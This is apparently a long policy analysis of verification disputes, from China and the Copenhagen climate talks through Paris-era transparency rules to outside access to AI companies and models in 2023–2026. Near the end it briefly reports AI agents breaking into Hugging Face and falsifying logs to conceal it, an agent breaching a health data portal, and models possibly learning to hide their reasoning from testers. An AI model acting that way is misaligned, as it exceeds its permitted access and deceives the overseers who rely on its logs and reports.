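The American demand for verification came partly from the Senate, where a treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote. *The Copenhagen Challenge* (Lee and Johnston 2010) cites Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who supported limits on American emissions. He warned that a deal without outside checks on China would help opponents of such limits, who said climate laws would send American jobs abroad.

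Four days into the conference, talks on the subject had stalled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Enforcement of nations' reduction promises is an obstacle at climate talks*, the American envoy Todd Stern argued that developing countries already submitted to scrutiny by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization. These reviews are useful comparisons, but they are milder than Stern's demand sounded, and neither ends in a penalty. IMF staff visit a country, question its officials and publish an opinion on its economy. At the World Trade Organization, trade officials question each other about their policies.

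China said it would audit its own cuts rigorously but would not accept outside scrutiny. *President Obama's Chances of Success in Copenhagen* (Chandler and Smith, 2009) describes this as a matter of principle for Beijing. China thought that a country that had volunteered a target deserved the same trust as American companies, which reported their own pollution under the Clean Air Act. The comparison is not quite fair, because those companies report to a government that can inspect and fine them. On 16 December, China, India, Brazil and South Africa together promised large cuts relative to expected emissions and insisted that outsiders would not verify them.

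The next day Secretary of State Hillary Clinton offered American support for a fund that would reach $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries deal with climate change. She made that support conditional on transparency from China and other large developing economies. If there was not even a commitment to pursue transparency, she said, "that is a kind of deal breaker for us".

China did not want the money for itself. Stern had already said that he did not envisage American public funds going there, and Beijing Review (2010), a Chinese state magazine, reports that Premier Wen Jiabao told African and island leaders that China would never compete with them for "even a single cent". The offer put pressure on China through these countries, which could blame China if the fund collapsed. Lee and Johnston quote a critic of Beijing who admired this as "a clever trap". India's environment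 minister, Jairam Ramesh, said that Bangladesh's prime minister had asked him whether India would deny her country the money.

The same day, China's vice foreign minister, He Yafei, said his government would consider voluntary "international exchanges" of information. Wen repeated the offer on 18 December in his conference speech, *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation* (2009). He said China would improve its domestic statistics and monitoring, publish more, and take part in "international exchanges, dialogue and cooperation". The speech did not mention international verification. President Obama replied from the same platform that verification measures need not be intrusive or infringe sovereignty, but that without accountability an agreement would be "empty words on a page".

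### The last two days at Copenhagen

The participants disagree about what happened next, starting with why Wen stayed away from leaders' meetings. Dialogue Earth's *Wen comments on Copenhagen* (2010) reproduces the account he gave at a press conference three months later. He said that at the Danish queen's banquet on the evening of 17 December, a European leader showed him a list for a small meeting that night, which included China although nobody had told the Chinese delegation. Wen had his foreign minister telephone Clinton and sent He Yafei to the meeting, where He began by protesting that he had come uninvited.

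Wen's explanation for his absence is believable for Thursday night, but it does not account for all of Friday. Cao, in *When China said "no"*, notes that India's envoy raised the missing invitation at the time. Western accounts treat the absence as a snub, and Lee and Johnston think Wen skipped a meeting with Obama to show his anger at the American tactics. But Wen was describing Thursday night, before Obama had arrived, while the Western complaints are mainly about Friday. Lin and Buhi report that He Yafei also took the premier's place on Friday morning, when Obama met 17 other leaders. A Brookings commentary, *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities*, describes second-level Chinese officials at meetings of heads of state that afternoon and calls this clumsy.

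Obama and Wen met privately for 55 minutes after the speeches. Xinhua's *Premier Wen at Copenhagen conference* (2009), an official Chinese account, lists measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) among the subjects discussed and says both leaders "showed some flexibility". The White House said only that they had made progress.

The decisive meeting came that evening. American officials said that Obama and Clinton burst in on Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. A senior Brazilian negotiator remembered Obama's entrance but did not confirm that he was uninvited. Brookings, citing informed accounts, reports that Wen accepted language that would make some international verification possible, and that members of his own delegation openly objected. One of them shouted and wagged his finger at Obama, and Wen told the interpreter not to translate. Lee and Johnston identify the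 delegate who shouted as Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate official.

Brookings asks whether Wen had exceeded his authority or his officials were protecting themselves at home. Lee and Johnston suggest that Xie was furious because he had spent months quietly discussing the details of MRV with the Americans before Washington turned it into a public ultimatum. Both explanations could be true. Lee and Johnston's has some support, since little of the final wording was new and the two governments, according to reports, had largely agreed on MRV during Obama's visit to China that November.

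A late draft of the agreement, published in Scientific American's *Draft text of new "Copenhagen Accord"*, had a bracket where the United States and China would supply the wording on international review. They supplied "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines "that will ensure that national sovereignty is respected". China would verify its self-financed actions at home and report on them every two years, and other governments could analyse the reports and discuss them with it. Actions with foreign funding would still face international verification (University of Georgia School of Law, 2010). China had won its reading of Bali on the foreign-funded actions, but had agreed to discuss the rest with other governments.

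Lin and Buhi call this part of the accord a step backwards because it had no penalties or means of enforcement. That is fair compared with Kyoto's rules for rich countries, but China had never accepted those. Under the accord, it agreed to report far more often than it had previously been obliged to, and to answer questions. China Daily (2009) said the accord reflected an international consensus on several points, including "transparency of actions". But several governments objected to the accord, so the conference merely took note of it and it had no formal force.

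### Why China refused

Wen argued in his speech that it was fair to treat countries differently because developed countries had produced 80% of the carbon dioxide since the Industrial Revolution and still had far higher emissions per person. This is a strong argument against equal cuts but a weaker one against review, because review restricts nobody's emissions and developed countries already accepted more of it than they were asking of China.

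Fear of binding limits explains more of China's resistance to international review. Lin and Buhi report that Chinese officials opposed even a global target because others might later use it to force steep national limits on China. Cao cites a calculation by Lü Xuedu, a Chinese delegate. If the world halved its 1990 emissions of 21 billion tonnes by 2050, it could emit 10.5 billion tonnes. China alone had emitted 6 billion in 2005, 57% of that allowance, and its economy was growing fast. Outside verification would not have imposed a limit, but it would have let other governments accuse China of missing a voluntary target.

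A finding that China had missed its target would also have given American and European governments grounds to tax Chinese imports. Their negotiators at Copenhagen refused to give up the option of taxing imports from countries with weak climate policies.

A wish to hide weak statistics is also a plausible motive, but there is less direct evidence for it. Later revisions showed that the figures were poor, and officials who suspected this had reason to keep foreigners from examining them. But no Chinese official is known to have given this reason, and a government with bad statistics may instead welcome help improving them.

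In *China in Copenhagen*, Conrad (2012) points out that China pursued an active climate policy at home while taking a stubborn position abroad. He attributes this to leaders who hesitated to let the country's new domestic interests shape its foreign policy. His account makes it less likely that China was simply planning to cheat, since the government was already pressing its own industry to save energy. Chinese companies had also admitted auditors under Kyoto. Together, this evidence suggests that Beijing objected much more to being judged by other governments than to outside inspection itself.

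### Review without a verdict

A year later, at Cancún in Mexico, governments gave the Copenhagen compromise formal standing by bringing its essential elements into the UN convention, according to *COP 16 Cancun*, a summary by the American climate policy institute C2ES. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November – 11 December 2010* records that negotiators worked on MRV and the new consultations for the whole two weeks, and that the organisers paired ministers from rich and developing countries to settle the hardest points. That autumn, Ramesh had circulated a proposal for a review without penalties, which helped reassure India and China.

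Developing countries would file a "biennial update report" every two years, starting in December 2014. The international consultations on these reports had to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". Governments agreed on further details at Durban in 2011 and Warsaw in 2013.

The process has two parts, and neither may include discussion of whether the country's policies are appropriate. First, a team of experts, most from developing countries and none from the country under review, analyses the report in Bonn, where the UN climate secretariat has its offices. The experts list which required elements the country has reported in full, in part or not at all, and ask it where it needs help. The country has three months to comment on the draft summary before the team publishes the final version. The country then presents its report to other governments in a public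 session of one to three hours and answers their questions.

At Cancún, negotiators protected the country under review by limiting what reviewers could conclude, rather than what they could see, as the nuclear and chemical treaties had done. This addressed China's actual objection, which was to being judged, because experts could ask about almost any figure but could not criticize a policy. The drawback is that a country can complete the review without anyone officially saying that its policies are failing.

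### One system for everyone

In September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping jointly endorsed an "enhanced transparency system" for the coming Paris conference, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted that December, replaced the separate treatment of developing countries with a single system for all parties. It also repeated the assurances of Cancún, requiring the system to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and to respect national sovereignty.

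China refused common rules in 2009 but accepted them in 2015, after negotiators had dropped the idea of setting national limits from outside. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it, so a review can embarrass a government but can't find it in breach for missing its target. This supports the view that Beijing had mainly feared the consequences of verification. It also fits the change in American demands, since by 2015 Washington wanted an agreement it would not have to send to the Senate.

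Governments wrote the detailed rules at Katowice in 2018. Every party submits a "biennial transparency report" containing its emissions inventory and an account of progress towards its target. Experts review the report, and other governments then question the country in public.

| Reviewers may | Reviewers may not |
|---|---|
| Ask for the data and methods behind a figure | Make political judgments |
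| Check the report against the common rules | Say whether the target is ambitious enough |
| Consider whether the country is meeting its own target | Say whether its policies are adequate |
| Recommend improvements to its reporting | Dispute a developing country's claim that it needs flexibility |

Reviewers can sometimes meet in the country concerned, and the rules call for such a visit for a party's first report. A developing country that needs flexibility can choose a review in Bonn instead. Visiting reviewers have no right to test a power station and mainly question the officials who compile the figures.

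The rules also cover secrecy in a single provision. Countries should break their emissions down as finely as possible, but may combine categories to protect "confidential business and military information". For example, a country with only one factory making a certain chemical can add that factory's emissions to those of another industry so that competitors can't work out how much the factory produces. Experts who see confidential data during a review may not publish them. Most governments have found this sufficient, which confirms that little of the dispute had been about secrets.

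A separate committee handles compliance but cannot impose penalties. It can take up a case on its own initiative if a party fails to submit a report. If a submitted report persistently conflicts with the rules, the committee needs the party's consent to discuss it. A government can therefore refuse a discussion that might show its figures are wrong.

### China's reports and its coal

China's reporting began late but has become more frequent. Five biennial updates were due between December 2014 and December 2022, and China had submitted three by the end of 2023.

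| Report | Submitted | Inventory for |
|---|---|---|
| **First national communication** | 2004 | 1994 |
| **Second national communication** | 2012 | 2005 |
| **First biennial update** | January 2017 | 2012 |
| **Third communication and second update** | 2019 | 2010 and 2014 |
| **Fourth communication and third update** | December 2023 | 2017 and 2018 |
| **First transparency report** | December 2024 | 2020 and 2021 |

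China's own statisticians revealed the largest known error in its figures. After an economic census found coal use that earlier surveys had missed, much of it in small companies and factories, the National Bureau of Statistics raised its estimates of annual coal use back to 2000, by as much as 17% in some years. It added about 600 million tonnes of coal for 2012 alone. If that coal was half carbon, burning it released 600 million × 0.5 × 44/12, or about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than Germany emits in a year. Foreign newspapers noticed the change in late 2015, shortly before the Paris conference.

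Dabo Guan and colleagues had already reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012 that emissions calculated from provincial energy statistics exceeded those calculated from national ones by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2010, about as much as Japan emitted. Provinces could count the same coal twice when it crossed a border, and their officials had reasons to exaggerate growth, while national surveys missed small mines. The 2015 revision raised the national figure towards the provincial total.

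Zhu Liu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that earlier studies had overestimated China's emissions. They tested coal from Chinese mines and reported in *Nature* in August 2015 that it released about 40% less carbon per tonne than the standard international values implied. An inventory compiled in good faith can thus be wrong by hundreds of millions of tonnes because it misstates either the amount of coal burned or its carbon content, and a reviewer in Bonn with the same statistics would have trouble finding either mistake.

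The errors in the coal figures matter less for China's 2009 promise than their size suggests. China promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020, so a revision that raises the emissions figures for both years by the same proportion doesn't change the result. But the result depends as much on the economic figures as on the coal figures. If a country's emissions rise from 6 billion to 9.9 billion tonnes while its output triples, its emissions per unit of output fall by 45%. If output grows only 2.7 times, they fall by 39%, and the country misses the target. China announced a cut of 48.4% by 2020. Climate reviewers can ask how it calculated this figure, but they don't audit its national accounts.

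China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, seriously tested the domestic auditing the country had offered in 2009. Power companies needed permits according to their emissions, and those that did not test their coal had to use a high standard value for its carbon content. Companies therefore had a reason to falsify test results. In March 2022 the environment ministry publicly named four consulting and testing firms that had falsified or mishandled data. The case counts in favour of the Chinese system because officials exposed the fraud themselves, but it also shows that the official figures rely on data from companies with a motive to cheat, and foreign reviewers cannot visit those companies on their own authority.

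### The first transparency reports and the American withdrawal

The first reports under the Paris rules were due on 31 December 2024, though small island states and the least developed countries may report when they can. More than 80 countries, including China and the United States, met the deadline, and the total passed 100 during 2025. China's inventory ended with 2021, the earliest final year allowed for developing countries that use the flexibility in the rules. Other countries had to include 2022.

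Expert teams began reviewing the reports in 2025, and governments started questioning each other about them at that year's climate meetings. The second round of reports is due at the end of 2026. Until experts can compare two reports from the same country, they can say more about whether the country followed the format than about whether its account of its progress is reliable.

By then the United States, which had done the most to demand transparency, had stopped providing it. President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In April 2025 the government failed to submit its annual emissions inventory to the United Nations, although its experts had prepared one. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the document under the freedom of information law. At the Copenhagen summit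 in 2009, one of the group's directors had told the Los Angeles Times that a carbon market could not work without transparency.

In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to stop requiring most large polluters to report their emissions. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention itself, effective a year after formal notice. The United States had also missed reporting deadlines during his first term, and filed the overdue reports only in 2021. China's reporting has been late and incomplete, but it has moved towards more disclosure under the same leader who accepted the Paris rules, whereas American disclosure now depends on who wins elections.

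The European Union has meanwhile found a way to verify emissions without relying on a climate treaty. Since January 2026 importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods have had to pay for the carbon dioxide released in making them. A foreign producer can let the EU apply a default value, which is usually unfavourable, or supply its own figures and have an accredited verifier check them, normally with a visit to the plant. China objects to the charge as a unilateral trade barrier, much as it objected to the threat of such taxes in 2009. But each Chinese company can decide for itself whether to admit a verifier, and doing so usually lowers the charge.

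### Measuring from outside

Obama told reporters at the end of the Copenhagen conference that verification would not be much of a problem, because "we can actually monitor a lot of what takes place through satellite imagery". Satellites had helped arms control out of a similar impasse, but his remark was optimistic for carbon dioxide. NASA's first satellite built to measure the gas had crashed into the ocean on launch that February, and its replacement was not launched until 2014. Japan had one in orbit, but its coverage was limited. Analysts could see power stations and coal heaps in ordinary satellite pictures, but could only guess at emissions.

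Today's instruments measure how much sunlight the carbon dioxide between the ground and space absorbs. Scientists then have to turn this amount of gas into a rate of emission. A rise of one part per million through the whole column of air corresponds to about 16 grams of extra carbon dioxide over each square metre. If a plume with that average excess is 5 kilometres wide and the wind carries it along at 5 metres a second, the source is emitting

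16 × 5,000 × 5 = 400,000 grams a second,

or between 12 and 13 million tonnes a year, about as much as a large coal-fired power station. But one part per million is only about a quarter of one percent of the carbon dioxide already in the air. If the wind is really blowing at 6 metres a second, the source is emitting 480,000 grams a second, and the answer is about 17% too low. The satellite also gets only a brief look, in daylight and under clear skies, and may not return for more than two weeks, during which the plant may run harder or shut down.

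Measuring a whole country's emissions remotely is harder, because its forests, crops and soils absorb and release far more carbon dioxide than its chimneys do, and the amount changes with the weather. Air samples can help distinguish the sources, since fossil fuels contain no carbon-14 and plants do, but scientists need many samples from in and around the country. An uncertainty of 10% on China's emissions is more than a billion tonnes, about the size of the 2015 coal revision. Remote measurement could therefore detect a very large lie, but could not show whether China had cut its emissions per unit of output by 39% or 45%.

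Methane leaks are easier to detect than carbon dioxide emissions because the air contains much less methane, so a big leak stands out. Experts who only read reports can still miss them. The United States had submitted inventories to foreign reviewers for years when Ramón Alvarez and colleagues, in *Science* in 2018, estimated from measurements that its oil and gas industry was leaking about 60% more methane than the official inventory showed. Finding a leak also doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. The UN Environment Programme alerts governments and companies when satellites detect large methane plumes, and in October 2025 it reported that about 12% of its alerts had received replies.

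The best case for measuring emissions without a country's consent is CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once common in insulating foam. Under a different treaty, the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had started rising again. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from a campaign group had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

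CFC-11 has no natural sources, and the Montreal Protocol bans nearly all production, so any large new plume was evidence of a violation. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had benefited from a total ban in the same way. Carbon dioxide has natural sources and every country emits it legally, so reviewers have to determine how much each country emits. Even with CFC-11, monitoring stations could only narrow the search to a region. Chinese police and environmental inspectors had to find the factories, and foreigners could not compel them to search.

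A government may object to outside measurements even when no inspectors enter its territory. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began measuring fine soot particles on its own roof and publishing the readings, which often showed much worse air than officials described. In June 2012 a Chinese vice minister for the environment, Wu Xiaoqing, demanded that foreign embassies stop, saying they were breaching diplomatic conventions and interfering in China's internal affairs. The embassy continued, and by early 2013 China was publishing hourly readings of the same pollutant from hundreds of its own stations.

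## How governments and AI firms have answered demands for access, 2023–2026

China's proposals for international rules on AI rest on the principle Wu Xiaoqing invoked against the embassy's air monitor. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked suppliers of AI products to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposed using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs. The initiative also supports testing AI systems according to their risk, but gives no foreign body the right to carry out the tests. China again included respect for sovereignty among the principles of an action plan it released in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

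Chinese officials inspect AI companies at home. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the public must, if officials ask, explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential. In 2024 an employee of a company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that a team from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had carried out an audit in its conference room. Beijing therefore does not object to the inspection of AI firms as such. This is consistent with objecting to foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty or secrecy, because those objections concern judgment and spying by foreigners.

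The United States has rejected international control more bluntly. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. A day earlier, Trump had offered an American-led AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. The two positions are compatible if the US government objects mainly to bodies it does not lead.

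In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, along with a yearly meeting for governments to discuss it. The panel cannot bind anyone or demand documents. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against them, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though no international body was asking to inspect American laboratories at the time. The panel only reads published research, so it threatens no trade secrets, and the American objection was almost purely about sovereignty.

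### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments have been more willing to talk to each other. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They announced its terms after President Xi visited Washington that September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and includes an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. It uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry announced much the same terms but kept the word AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

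Under the announced terms, neither provision includes an inspection or obliges either government to open a laboratory, hand over a document or let the other side test a model. The commitment to warn is also vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

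Recent accidents had given both governments a reason to want such a channel. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could explain the accident by telephone, but Beijing would have no right to check the explanation.

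Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also said that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information. Secrecy can therefore be a problem even without inspectors, because a government trying to show that an agent had escaped by accident might have to reveal what the agent could do and how its developer had tried to contain it.

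On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would learn something about how the other tests models, but would not get to test the other's models itself.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under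 human control.

*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's statement mentions no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

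An earlier promise also came with no way to check it. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) says this followed months of reported resistance. Checking the promise would be hard. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but the images cannot show whether an officer or a program selected a target. To find out, inspectors would need to see command procedures and military software, which are among the last things either country would show them.

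Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US–China relationship allows. In remarks reported by VOA, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The leaders' next meeting was due in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

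### Location checks and kill switches

American lawmakers have also proposed checks that would not require sending inspectors abroad. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the limits by buying chips through other countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would allow exports of advanced chips only if they had a means of verifying their location, for example by timing how quickly they respond to a signal from a known place. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

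A location check lets American officials verify where a chip is, whereas Foster's proposed lock on starting the chip would let them disable a machine inside another country. Governments might well refuse such a lock even if they could tolerate location checks.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The agency cited American calls for chip tracking and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to supply documents but published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

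Beijing's fear was reasonable, since members of Congress were openly asking for remote controls. It also suited China's aim of getting its companies to buy Chinese chips, and over the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged them from buying the H20. More than a year later, according to AsiaOne, Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, a better Nvidia chip that Washington allows it to buy under licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. The summons is therefore good evidence that American control of chips is politically useful to its opponents in China, but weaker evidence of how much Chinese officials feared the H20.

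Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, also opposed the American proposals, writing that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that hackers would eventually find any hidden control, and that one flaw could endanger hospitals, banks and everything else that runs on the chips. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in it, and buyers did not trust it.

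This argument is strong against a secret switch, though Nvidia also had sales to protect, since few foreign buyers would want a chip that Washington could turn off. The argument is weaker against a location check that the buyer knows about and can examine. Nvidia seems to have accepted this distinction. In December 2025 it described optional software that let customers monitor their chips, including their location, and said the software gave nobody remote control. Buyers could accept the software because it was optional, but a smuggler would not install it, so it was of little use for enforcing export limits.

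The dispute is an imperfect guide to arms control, because the American bills would have applied American law to chips in other countries without placing a matching duty on the United States. Earlier arms control inspection was reciprocal, with Americans watching a Soviet plant at Votkinsk and Soviets watching an American plant at Magna. Nobody has yet offered China a chip check that both countries designed and accepted.

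On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move.

### Trade secrets against disclosure laws

AI companies have made their most explicit trade-secret claims against laws that require them to publish information. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data sets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them.

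xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in federal court on 29 December 2025. It argued that its choice of data sets, their size and its methods of cleaning them were trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation. It also claimed that the law was vague and compelled it to speak. The claim about data was plausible in principle. Rival developers use similar chips and published methods, so the choice and preparation of data can account for much of the difference between their models.

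In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its data in general terms and had not shown that the required summary would reveal any particular secret. The decision left the case open but put the burden on the company to say what it would lose. A company can do that without making the secret public, because courts let litigants file confidential evidence under seal. The Monsanto engineer's trial visit had given the chemical industry this kind of specific evidence, but xAI had offered the court nothing comparable.

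Other state laws let companies protect secrets from the start. California's law on the most powerful models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed, justify the removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed, and investigators can later ask for the full text.

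New York's legislature went further in the bill it passed in June 2025. The public would see a redacted safety plan, but state officials could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. This resembles the classes of information under the chemical weapons treaty, which gave the inspectorate more than it gave the public. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

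### What the European Commission may demand

The European Union has the broadest written powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. To do this, it may request access through the developer's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

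That clause of the Act does not mention model weights. It may cover a test on weights that remain on the developer's machines, but it does not clearly entitle the Commission to a copy of them.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company also risks restrictions on selling its model in Europe. These penalties give the Commission more leverage than any arms inspectorate, but only over companies that want European customers, since a developer that stays out of the market has no obligations to the Commission. Foreign steelmakers can similarly choose whether to admit the verifiers of the European carbon charge.

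The AI Act's secrecy clause requires the Commission and the experts it employs to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside Europe only under a confidentiality arrangement. The 1972 rules for nuclear inspectors imposed similar duties, but the AI Act has no equivalent to the right to reject a particular inspector.

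Developers have also accepted some access voluntarily. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, which developers can follow as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the riskiest models who sign its safety chapter give the Commission their full safety plans, while the public may get only a summary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the parts on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

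The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. Companies answer such requests by sending documents to Brussels, without officials entering their offices. These requests are the Commission's least intrusive power, so they do not yet show how a company would respond to a demand for its source code.

### What outsiders have been able to see

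Government testers have had the most experience with models' outputs, the answers and actions a model produces. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading Western AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. But *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access before release. American and British testers examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before both came out later that year.

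Testing of this kind is relatively easy for a company to accept because it does not reveal how the company trained its model. Testers send questions or tasks to the model on the company's computers and record what it does, so they can learn, for example, that it helps with a cyberattack. But they cannot tell whether the company has a more capable model it has not shown them, or whether it will later change the one they tested. Access has also depended on the company's consent. Britain has no law that compels developers to submit models. In the United States, President Biden's order required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

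Some companies have given government testers access to more than their models' outputs. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the American and British institutes versions of its models with fewer protections, details of how its safeguards worked, and scores from the software that screens conversations. OpenAI said it had given the British institute internal information about its safeguards. It also reported that the American institute had found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined these flaws with another technique to take over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is the clearest benefit a company has reported from wider access, but the companies chose which tests to describe.

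In 2025, OpenAI let METR, a Californian research group that tests AI agents, read GPT-5's reasoning, the working text the model produces before its answer. OpenAI staff also answered a list of questions about the model's training. METR needed those answers because training could have taught the model to hide its real reasoning, but it could not verify them. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had the right to approve METR's report before publication. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty must consider a host's request to remove secrets, but the host has no right to approve their conclusions.

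AI firms have opened their training data mainly under pressure from courts. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let experts for authors suing it over copyright search its data on a secured computer with no internet connection. The experts could not bring in recording devices. OpenAI set up separate virtual machines for *The New York Times*, which had also sued. That November, the newspaper's lawyers said that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their experts' work, though the lawyers did not believe the erasure was deliberate. These arrangements resemble managed access and show that a company can let a hostile party's experts examine training data without handing it over. The erasure also illustrates that inspectors can lose their work when the host controls the equipment.

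The table lists the access that is publicly known. Some developers, including Meta and several Chinese companies, have published the weights of certain models for anyone to copy, so the last row covers only models whose developers keep the weights private.

| Kind of access | Who has received it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs** | American and British government institutes, METR | Companies may decline |
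| **Documents** | The same institutes in part; the European Commission by law | The public may see only summaries or redacted versions |
| **Staff** | METR, which put questions to OpenAI | METR could not check the answers |
| **Training data** | Experts for parties suing OpenAI | Search on equipment OpenAI controlled |
| **Source code** | The European Commission may request it | No publicly known use of this power |
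| **Private weights** | No publicly known transfer to an inspector | Risk of theft |

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company can ask follow-up questions and notice changes between formal tests. But working there does not guarantee the right to read training records, run tests on unreleased models or publish a critical finding without the company's approval. A treaty specified what the resident inspectors at Votkinsk could check, and equivalent terms for embedded evaluators would specify whether they have these rights.

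On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. To check whether a company follows its own procedures, an auditor may need documents and interviews with staff but does not necessarily need access to the model weights. Foreign governments have no part in the accord. Because the checking stays within the United States, the accord meets the American government's objection to international control, but a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on the auditors' reports.

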